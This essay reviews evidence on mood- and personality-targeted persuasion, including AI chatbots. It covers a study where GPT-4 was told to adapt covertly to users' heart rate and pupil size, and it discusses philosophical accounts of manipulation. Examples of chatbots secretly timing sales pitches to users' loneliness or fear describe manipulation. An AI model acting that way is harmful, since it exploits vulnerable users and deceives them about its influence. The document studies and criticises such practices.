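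Careful thought can weaken the influence of a mood or reverse it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which sad and angry people misjudged how likely saddening and angering events were, but the bias reversed among those who put more mental effort into the task. The researchers thought these people may have been more aware of where their feelings came from. In another experiment, people who had to name their current emotion thought about its cause, and the emotion then stopped affecting their judgements of well-being.

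If this holds outside the laboratory, a chatbot that tells users "you sound upset, and it may be affecting this decision" would reduce the effect of an incidental mood, while the effect would persist if the chatbot didn't disclose its estimate. Telling users should work less well for integral emotions. Someone who is afraid of an operation already knows what is causing the fear, and that cause is relevant to the decision.

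### Ego depletion

Some philosophers who write about manipulation rely on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. If that were true, a persuader could wear people down with one temptation after another until they gave in. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment: some participants do a task that requires self-control, others do an easier version, and then everyone does a second task that requires self-control. If ego depletion is real, the first group should perform worse on the second task.

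Later studies have cast doubt on the ego-depletion effect, which published research once seemed to establish. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own meta-analysis found an effect of d = 0.62, which fell almost to zero when other researchers corrected for bias in the published literature. A joint replication by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants then found no effect. In *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) also found no effect, using an analysis they had registered in advance. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found none in data from another large replication project.

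Defenders of ego depletion reply that the replications did not deplete participants' self-control. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, argues that the 23 laboratories left out important features of the original task, in which participants first formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to override it. Englert and Bertrams think that even a later multi-site test left the question open. But an argument about manipulation needs positive evidence that self-control runs out, and there is little after these failed replications. The argument could instead rely on ordinary tiredness, which changed how much work people would accept in *Failures in Forecasting*. That is a weaker premise, because being tired of a task is different from losing the ability to resist temptation.

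The history of ego depletion is also a reason to be cautious about the evidence on sadness and spending, where the pooled estimate comes from only two small studies. The evidence on fear is stronger, since Wake and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias and found few.

### How much influence this allows

The same emotion can help or hinder a persuader, depending on what the persuader wants. Fear tends to make people avoid risk, and accepting an offer from a stranger is a risk. A chatbot that frightens a user about burglary may sell an alarm, or it may make the user suspicious of the chatbot. If the message is frightening but offers no manageable way to deal with the threat, the user may stop reading.

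Most of these experiments compare people in different moods who face the same choice, so they are better evidence for timing than for matching, which works only if different messages are best for different moods. Fear and anger are the obvious candidates for matching because they should push risky choices in opposite directions, but the laboratory evidence that anger affects such choices is weak.

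None of the emotional states in these studies came close to determining a person's choice. Many sad participants valued the water bottle less than many neutral ones did. But suppose, using invented numbers, that people accept a late-night offer 2% of the time when they are calm and 3% when they are low. Even a change that small can matter to a company with many users, as in the earlier example of the imperfect detector, or to one user who faces the same choice many times.

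If a single user accepts each offer with probability p, and the decisions are independent, the probability of accepting at least one of n offers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 30 nights, this is about 45% for someone who is calm throughout and 60% for someone who is low throughout. Real decisions are not independent, and a person who has refused 29 offers has probably learned to ignore them. So repetition would usually add less than the formula implies, unless the system learns from each refusal and changes the next offer.

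## Experiments on influence targeted at profiles and emotional states

Few experiments compare a targeted message with a good generic one. More often, researchers compare a message that suits the recipient with one that suits the opposite kind of person, or with no message. Both comparisons can make targeting look more effective than it is.

### Facebook's experiment and the leaked document

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a 2012 Facebook experiment on the feeds of 689,003 users, conducted without targeting them by profile or emotional state. Whenever an affected user loaded the feed, the software left out each post containing a positive word with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. A parallel experiment did the same with negative words. Control groups lost a similar share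 of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Cohen's d was 0.02 for the drop in positive words and 0.001 for the rise in negative words. At 0.02, if random users from the affected and control groups were paired, the affected user would use positive words less often in about 50.6 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less overall, which was a more noticeable change.

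Sunstein concludes that Facebook "did indeed have power over the emotions of its users". Word counts can't quite establish that, since someone who joins a gloomy conversation may choose gloomier words without feeling worse. Kramer and his co-authors argue that mimicry cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding negative posts also made people use more positive words. But a user following the general tone of the feed might do that too. Kramer and his co-authors also note that the intervention was weak, and that on a network of Facebook's size even an effect of 0.001 would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

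The experiment tested only whether a platform can induce a mood. Facebook did not estimate how any user felt beforehand, so the results are not evidence about the effects of timing a message to a user's mood or matching its content to that mood.

It caused an outcry anyway, mostly about consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published in the same journal as the study, Verma explained that Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment as human research because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the usual American rules on research. Verma was still concerned that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

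In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document that described something much closer to targeting by emotional state. BuzzFeed News, in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, reported that the document ran to 23 pages. It claimed that Facebook could tell from posts and interactions when users as young as 14 felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Cabulea (2017), in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth*, reported that the data came from more than six million young people.

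Facebook called the story misleading. It stated in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis was based on anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target ads. It admitted that the research had not gone through its review process. *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Bellens, 2025) reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, later told US senators that the company had targeted teenagers in this way. Even if she is right, the targeting may not have worked, since companies often pay for advertising that has little effect.

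### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known field test targeted personality traits. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers choose users by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. In a database of users who had taken a personality questionnaire, those who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

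The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women, with some ads designed for introverts and others for extraverts. The second advertised a crossword app, with some ads designed for people high in openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty over convention, and others for people low in it. Both campaigns showed some people in each group ads that matched their personality and showed others ads designed for the opposite type. Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, and people who saw a matching crossword ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

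These ratios compare the right ad with the wrong one. The campaign totals also allow a comparison with the best single ad. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Matching ad | Opposite ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

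If the retailer had shown the introverts' ad to everyone, and half the audience was introverted, it would have made about 13.6 sales per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 if it had matched the ads. Matching would then have raised sales by 11% rather than 54%, and with only 390 purchases in the whole campaign, a difference that small could be chance. The crossword company would have done at least as well by showing everyone its ad for people low in openness, which worked better on them and no worse on everyone else. As in the earlier example of the imperfect detector, knowing the audience adds nothing when one message works best on both groups.

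The third campaign used a more useful baseline, the company's usual ad for a bubble-shooting game, which promised "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!" The target audience, people who liked similar games, was introverted on average, so Matz and colleagues wrote a quieter ad: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installs rose from about 32 to 37 per 10,000 people reached. The new ad might have been better for everyone, although the researchers report further analysis suggesting that this was not the only reason. They chose the wording to suit a trait, introversion, but it appeals to tiredness, which is a state, so a tired extravert might have liked it just as much.

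Eckles and colleagues raised a different objection, that Facebook does not show ads to a random selection of the chosen audience. Its software tries to show each ad to the users most likely to respond. Among introverts, for example, it might have shown one ad to keen beauty shoppers and another to less interested women, so sales would have differed even if the wording had no effect. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results.

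Braun and Schwartz (2024) strengthened this objection with an online experiment in which the platform's own testing tool showed different ads to different mixes of users. They explain that this can change the measured size of an effect and even reverse its direction. The 2017 campaigns may still have found a real effect of matching, but nobody can tell from the sales figures how much of it came from the ads' wording.

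### Personalised messages written by AI

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can write persuasive messages for different types of person. In one study, people judged AI-written iPhone ads that appealed to different personality traits. More extraverted people rated the ad for extraverts as more effective and were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation of extraversion. People higher in openness also gave higher ratings to the ad that suited them, but the corresponding $19 increase in what they were willing to pay was not clearly different from zero.

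Research on political persuasion has found less support for targeting. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political microtargeting with language models in 2024, and a larger team led by Hackenburg published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in Science in 2025. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, cite both as large studies in which microtargeting added little over strong generic prompts. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, cite Hackenburg's team for the claim that personalised models are more persuasive. Both summaries can be right if personalisation gave a small advantage.

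Several differences in design could explain why Matz's team found gains and Hackenburg's found little. The iPhone study tested whether an ad appeals more to its intended audience than to other people, which can be true even if another ad appeals more to everyone. It also measured ratings and stated prices, which are probably easier to change than a political opinion. Subject matter may be important too. There is no correct reason to want a phone, so an ad can emphasize parties to one buyer and solitude to another. An argument about tax policy has to rely more on facts, and the same facts may be the strongest ones for most listeners.

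In a conversation, a generic chatbot, which has no profile of the user, can still respond to a worry as soon as the user mentions it, so it gets some of the information a profile would have contained. And if it supplies a lot of information, as the AI systems that beat championship debaters did, some of it will probably be relevant to any particular listener.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) separates the benefit of matching a message to its reader from the harm of mismatching it. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person read six short social media posts asking for charitable donations. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young,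 secular, left-leaning woman. People then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than posts by human writers.

Caffier and colleagues report mixed results on personalisation. False personalisation made messages less effective in their first experiment, and accurate personalisation made them more effective in the second. The first result matters for interpreting older studies that compared matched with mismatched messages. If a message for the wrong person does worse than a generic one, that comparison will suggest a benefit even when matching has no effect. The experiments involved very little money and tested demographic facts rather than personality or mood.

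Other results that seem relevant to personalisation don't isolate its effect. Caffier and colleagues mention a preprint in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised charitable donations, but the comparison was with conversations on an unrelated topic. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of using an AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02, on much the same scale as d). Only one of their 12 estimates involved personalisation. Their search ended in May 2025, and the experiments against expert debaters and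 canvassers have since found a clear advantage for AI.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues also tested whether emotional messages persuade better. GPT-5 argued with participants over several turns, and people reported their belief after each one. More emotional messages did not clearly shift people's beliefs further, either in 32 standard conversations or in 750 debates from an earlier study. But averages may hide differences between people. In one analysis, about half of the participants hardly changed their minds, while the others changed their beliefs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Those whose beliefs changed a lot had tended to receive more emotional messages. Emotional appeals may work on some people and put others off, in which case knowing the person would help.

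### Using heart rate and pupil size

Wei and colleagues at Adelaide University tested whether signals from a person's body can help a chatbot persuade them. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant chose four topics on which they had a clear opinion, such as AI ethics, education or the cost of living. GPT-4 Turbo then argued the opposite side in four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes.

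In two of the conversations, the researchers gave the model a summary of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with the person's resting averages. They also told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants did not know about the sensing during the first two conversations, one with the data and one without. Before the last two, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size.

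Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing, which is below the middle of the scale, and 2.33 without it. The difference was 1.42 points, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 2.17. Across the whole session, people's opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing, with a plausible range from almost zero (0.06) to 1.07. These opinion figures include the conversations after the disclosure, so they do not measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

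If the result is right, a few crude physiological measurements doubled how often people moved towards the chatbot's view. That is a much larger effect than most research on personality would suggest, and it calls for caution because small studies like this one are more likely than big ones to produce large estimates by luck. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, and some opinions are easier to change than others.

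A more basic problem is that the sensing condition changed two things at once, giving the model the signals and telling it to infer a state and adapt to it. In a preliminary test, judges assessed whether replies seemed to adapt to the speaker's emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both data and instructions, but in only 38 with the instructions alone and 7 with the data alone. So the model needed some data to react to, but the data may not have had to be accurate. It might have replied to a calm person in the same way if told that their pulse was unsteady.

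A better control would give the model the same instructions but another participant's signals. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with those signals, its advantage would have come from the style the instructions produced. There are signs that the style changed, since 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92% without it, and the conversations were slightly shorter. Participants may have found the chatbot more convincing because it made more assertions and asked fewer questions. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model read anyone's emotions correctly, and they caution against treating the result as evidence that it did.

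Telling people about the sensing had an uncertain effect. Ratings of persuasiveness fell sharply after the disclosure, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, which was not clearly different from zero. But everyone learned about the sensing at the halfway point, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also have contributed. Opinions moved about as much in the second half as in the first. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". A general notice of this kind gives people less information than a chatbot that tells them which mood it has inferred and how it is using that inference.

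*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* compared political ads that matched people's openness with ads that did not. The matched ads remained more persuasive even when people knew about the targeting, which also suggests that warnings have limits.

### Persuading without modelling the other person

An AI may not need to understand a person's state of mind to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others believe and want. "Planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to decide what to say to change what someone does.

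Nine facts describe how the three proposals affect three outcomes, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target is missing four. If the target learns a particular two of these, it should switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it should choose something else. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to mention and which to withhold based on what the target already knows and cares about. The persuader could see this information in the "revealed" condition but had to ask or guess in the "hidden" condition.

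The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on three kinds of target. The percentages show how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed values | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
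| Person acting on their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 did very badly against the program when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted, but in the same condition it persuaded about half of the real people. It did this mostly by talking rather than asking questions. With people who acted on their own values, it disclosed about five facts per game and asked about their knowledge or values less than once. The researchers calculated that the same messages would rarely have persuaded the program. People may have volunteered useful information, gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose, or changed their minds about what mattered. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people effectively without planning around their mental states.

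The bottom row also suggests that information about a person can help a great deal when someone else supplies it. When o3 could see the target's survey answers, its success rose from 43% to 94%. This comparison rests on only 23 and 18 games, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the games because the target's first choice did not fit the values in the survey. When they relaxed that rule, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. A newer model might also be better at asking questions and so have less need for a profile.

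The researchers told o3 what people knew and valued, which in this game determined which facts to reveal, but nothing about their emotions. Knowing about a strong feeling towards the decision itself could be useful in the same way. A persuader who knows that a patient fears anaesthesia in particular knows which risk to discuss or avoid. Learning that she had a bad day at work would not help the persuader choose between facts about the operation, although it might suggest a better time to raise the subject.

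### Traits and momentary states

There is moderately strong evidence that people tend to respond better to messages that suit their personality than to messages designed for the opposite type. Researchers have found this with real purchases, ratings of ads and political messages. The evidence that matched messages work better than a good generic message is much weaker. The added benefit of matching was small or absent in the 2017 campaigns and appears to be small in political conversations. Predictions that personality profiles will let AI control what people buy or how they vote go far beyond these results.

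The evidence is too weak to estimate the effect of targeting momentary emotional states. Facebook's experiment altered feeds without using anyone's mood to target them, and the leaked document included no test of whether such targeting worked. Wei and colleagues adapted messages to signals from the person during the conversation, but they studied only 24 people and did not check whether the signals were informative. Laboratory research on fear and sadness makes some advantage plausible, particularly for timing, but it did not test a persuader who had to detect the emotion first.

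Small advantages would also be very hard for outside researchers to find. In the invented example of the imperfect detector, inferring moods at about the accuracy measured so far raised the share of people persuaded from 13.0% to 13.5%. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 72,000 people in each group. A large platform could run it on its own users, but few university researchers could. The lack of published evidence for such small gains is therefore only weak evidence that they do not exist.

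## Whether manipulation must be hidden or bypass reason

On one influential account, an influence is manipulative when people cannot see what someone is doing to them, while on an older account it is manipulative when it bypasses their reasoning. The size of the effect does not determine whether an influence is manipulative.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, in contrast to persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can offer them overtime pay, threaten to fire them or argue that they would earn more commission. In each case, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. But if she threatens to fire them without the authority to do so, she manipulates them, because although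 they know she is influencing them, they misunderstand how.

Susser and colleagues put a lot of weight on whether people are aware of the influence on them, as two of their examples show. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in. According to Susser and colleagues, these friends have led you to a worse decision but have not manipulated you, because you knew what they were doing. Other friends, who know that you worry about your weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though you would agree that you made the better choice.

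*Online Manipulation* treats hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation. In its account, exploiting a person's weaknesses is the means of manipulation, and targeting makes it worse. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three philosophers include targeting and exploitation in the definition. They call an influence hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their decision.

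On this account, the practice that the leaked Facebook document described would clearly be manipulative if Facebook engaged in it, because few teenagers would know why an advert had appeared at that moment. Susser and colleagues also consider some practices at Uber, the ride-hailing company, manipulative. Its maps blurred the difference between current and predicted demand, which misled drivers about where they could earn more. They judge differently a message telling a driver that she is $10 short of earning $330, which exploits people's attachment to goals but does so openly. If the app secretly timed such messages to the days when a driver's bills came due, that would raise concerns about manipulation. The companion article condemns a similar use of timing, in which a psychiatrist's adverts reach people with suspected depression only at the hours when they feel worst.

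The political theorist Alan Ware wrote in 1981 that the target of manipulation either does not know or does not understand how the manipulator affects their choices. In 2005 Alan Strudler described manipulation as working through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Strudler's condition is harder to meet than Ware's. Suppose a chatbot waits until a user is having a bad night to mention a sleeping drug, and she would have accepted the suggestion even if she had known about the timing. Her ignorance of the chatbot's influence meets Ware's condition but not Strudler's, because the suggestion would have worked without it. Strudler offered his condition as sufficient for manipulation rather than as a full definition, so his view leaves open whether the chatbot manipulated her.

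### Why profiling makes hiding easier

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow observed that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, so few manipulators know enough to exploit them. Susser and colleagues argue that technology has removed this limit. Constant tracking reveals when and how a person is easiest to influence, and patterns across large groups may expose weaknesses that the person has never noticed. Websites and apps can then act on this information immediately, for example by sending a notification at a chosen moment. People also stop noticing technology once it becomes familiar.

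The evidence on mood detection and targeted messages suggests that the first part of this argument is overstated, since software is still poor at inferring an individual's emotional state. But an influence can be hidden even when it is based on a wrong inference. If a platform wrongly concludes that a user is lonely and secretly chooses its messages accordingly, she is no better able to notice than if it had been right.

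### Influences that nobody notices

People fail to notice many influences that are not manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation. You may never notice what she does, but she is not trying to hide it. Susser and colleagues can accept this example because they count an influence as manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden.

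Sunstein pointed out that governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them work, so it is unclear how much they would have to reveal for the influence not to be hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. Anyone who sees a picture of a diseased lung can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking by informing and disgusting them. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden.

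This answer gives a workable standard for chatbots. Most people would expect a chatbot to reply more gently to someone who sounds upset, so the gentler tone is not hidden. They would probably not expect it to hold a sales offer for that moment. But under this standard, a practice could stop being manipulative simply because everyone came to expect it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, ask whether internet users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal can really be unaware of what platforms do. If they are aware, the hidden-influence account seems to excuse the companies whose conduct is most notorious.

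### Manipulation in the open

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are easy to notice. One response is that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence is not. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, defends a related view that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny those intentions later. One of his opening cases is a lobbying organisation that makes its marketing look like utility bills to get people's attention. A companion chatbot that presents a sales pitch as concern for the user would also fit this description.

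However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intentions are often obvious too, as when a teenager nags for a new phone or teenagers press a friend to smoke. Neither tactic seems to depend on the teenagers being able to deny what they want.

Klenk collects several cases of open manipulation. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online targeting who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but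 she begins to have doubts.

Susser and colleagues reply that the influence in such cases was coercion if the person could not resist it, and that if she could, she was merely moved by bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire. The advertisers do not threaten her or remove any of her options, so calling their influence coercion uses the word very loosely. Saying she was moved by bad reasons treats repeated pressure on a sensitive subject as if it were a weak argument. The companion article gives another reply, that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried and failed to hide what they were doing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Gorin's employee does not hide his aim.

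A more promising defence distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that someone may know in a detached way that Facebook, or a charming date, is influencing them, yet lose sight of this while absorbed in the experience. This could explain why Zaire's expertise does not protect her. But people also become absorbed in novels and football matches, so a defender would have to explain why absorption hides an advert's influence but not a novel's.

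Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think, and she sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, he has not manipulated her. Klenk also finds it strange that her alertness should determine what he did. He worries that requiring manipulation to be hidden would make victims partly responsible for preventing it, and would encourage governments to educate users rather than restrain companies.

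This objection is weaker than the examples. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one but has still lied, and nobody concludes that people who believe lies are to blame. Similarly, Susser and colleagues say that trying to stay hidden is central to manipulation, and that the attempt succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. They also recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, because outsiders can rarely tell what changed a particular decision. A regulator could therefore act against a company that tried to hide its methods, whether or not any users noticed. Klenk considers a definition based on attempts but thinks it abandons the original view.

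Klenk acknowledges that dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden creates a dilemma. If the target knows about the influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion. The hidden-influence account avoided this dilemma by excluding open influence. To resolve it, Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. Even if one rejects that solution, the open cases are convincing enough to show that manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be.

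### Manipulation as bypassing reason

Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this is hard to turn into a definition. On a strict reading, a manipulative influence produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would qualify if a flashed message to drink Coke could send people to the shop without their thinking about it, though such techniques are almost certainly much less effective than people imagine. Eric Cave's work suggests also counting appeals to unconscious motives.

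If manipulation had to bypass deliberation entirely, nearly every ordinary case would be excluded. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty or afraid, she still deliberates, and the guilt or fear is one of the things she weighs. In the experiments on mood, the sad students who put a higher price on a water bottle were still comparing it with money. Under this strict reading, a chatbot that exploited someone's sadness would almost never count as manipulating them.

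On a looser reading, manipulation introduces non-rational influences into deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This definition covers Irving's tactics, but it also covers moral appeals and a graphic film about texting while driving, which may contain nothing new to viewers. Someone who applies the Golden Rule by asking a landlord to imagine being evicted in winter relies more on feeling than on facts, but few people would call this manipulation. Defining manipulation neutrally and adding that some of it is harmless does not help, because one would still need to know what separates the harmless kind from the rest.

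The obvious fix is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long regarded some emotions, such as a negative emotion towards an injustice, as rational responses to the world. Fear of lung cancer is a sensible response to smoking, so a warning that produces this fear would engage a smoker's reason rather than bypass it.

But once some emotional appeals count as rational, the definition no longer identifies the manipulative ones. Suppose one chatbot tells a sleepless user that long-term insomnia can damage her health and that she should see a doctor. Another dwells on heart attacks until she buys a supplement. Both work by making her afraid, but only the second seems manipulative, perhaps because the fear it causes is out of proportion to the risk, because the supplement would not reduce the risk, or because the chatbot serves the seller.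 These explanations are plausible, but none follows from the idea of bypassing reason. The distinction between integral and incidental emotion helps only a little, because a fear that is about the decision can still be exaggerated.

Gorin describes a case in which no one's reason is bypassed. A politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. Gorin thinks she manipulates them because she uses them purely as instruments. This case is less clear than his example of the alcoholic colleague, because the voters receive sound reasons and might see her only as a hypocrite. A profiling system could similarly select true and relevant arguments solely because they are likely to move a particular person. If that is wrong, bypassing reason does not explain why.

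Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators use people's ability to reason to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This fits Tonya, who keeps deliberating but does it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" can mean several things. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning has a reason to stay up for the company and a reason to sleep. Whether the chatbot has interfered with his response to his reasons depends on whether they are based on what he wants now, what would be good for him or what he would want on reflection.

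### What disclosure could achieve

An AI system's influence can remain hidden even after the system discloses it. Suppose a system announces at the start of a conversation that it senses the user's mood and adapts to it, but she cannot tell which replies this affects. Suppose also that it alters five of its next 20 replies. If she distrusts all 20, she wrongly discounts 15 of them, and if she trusts them all, the five influence her as they would have without the announcement. The announcement gives her a reason for general suspicion, but she still cannot weigh the influence on any particular choice, so the five influences remain hidden under Susser and colleagues' definition.

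Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about privacy notices. They argue that to neutralise manipulation, people would need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why. A short notice leaves this out, and a full one overwhelms the reader. In the Adelaide experiment, people's opinions moved about as much after they learned of the sensing as they had before.

A notice attached to each affected reply, such as "You sounded anxious, so I mentioned the guarantee first," would do more than a general one. But a language model can adapt to a user's mood without labelling it, so the company may not know which replies the mood affected. The company could remove the emotional cues from the conversation, generate a second reply and compare the two, but what people say about their feelings is often part of their question, so removing it can also change the question.

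In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. In a simple version of such a test, a designer could ask whether a tactic would still work if the system explained it. A system could probably say "I spoke more slowly because you sounded frightened" without harming the conversation, but saying "I waited until you were lonely to mention the subscription" would probably lose the sale.

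This simple version would fail some harmless influences and pass some manipulative ones. Tactfully soothing a nervous guest, though harmless, may stop working once the host explains the technique. But the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York already understood what her father was doing, and the personality-matched political adverts kept their advantage despite a warning.

People read even an accurate and specific notice while they are in the emotional state it describes. If a user reads that a chatbot is suggesting a longer conversation because she seems lonely, she knows what it is doing, but she is still lonely, and the conversation is still the easiest relief available.

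## Whether manipulation works by inducing mistakes or by pressure

Many philosophers define manipulation by its effect on a person's thinking, because a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden or bypassing reason. Some think manipulators trick people into making mistakes, while others think they apply pressure that falls short of coercion.

### Manipulation as trickery

Robert Noggle set out the most influential trickery account in 1996. He holds that beliefs, desires, emotions and attention each have a standard to meet. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, and desires should agree with what the person thinks she has reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make its most important features stand out, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Noggle compares these states to levers, and says people act manipulatively when they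 try to move someone's levers away from the proper settings. On this account, deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief.

Claudia Mills gave a similar account in 1995, but in terms of reasons. Her manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This describes a dishonest sales pitch well, but Barnhill thinks it is too narrow. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of her own account, gives the counterexample of a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house because buyers are more likely to make an offer when it smells good. The owner hasn't offered the buyers any reason, good or bad. Noggle's account covers the case, because the smell is a poor basis for wanting a house. It also explains why a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating anyone, since the smell is a good basis for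 wanting a cookie.

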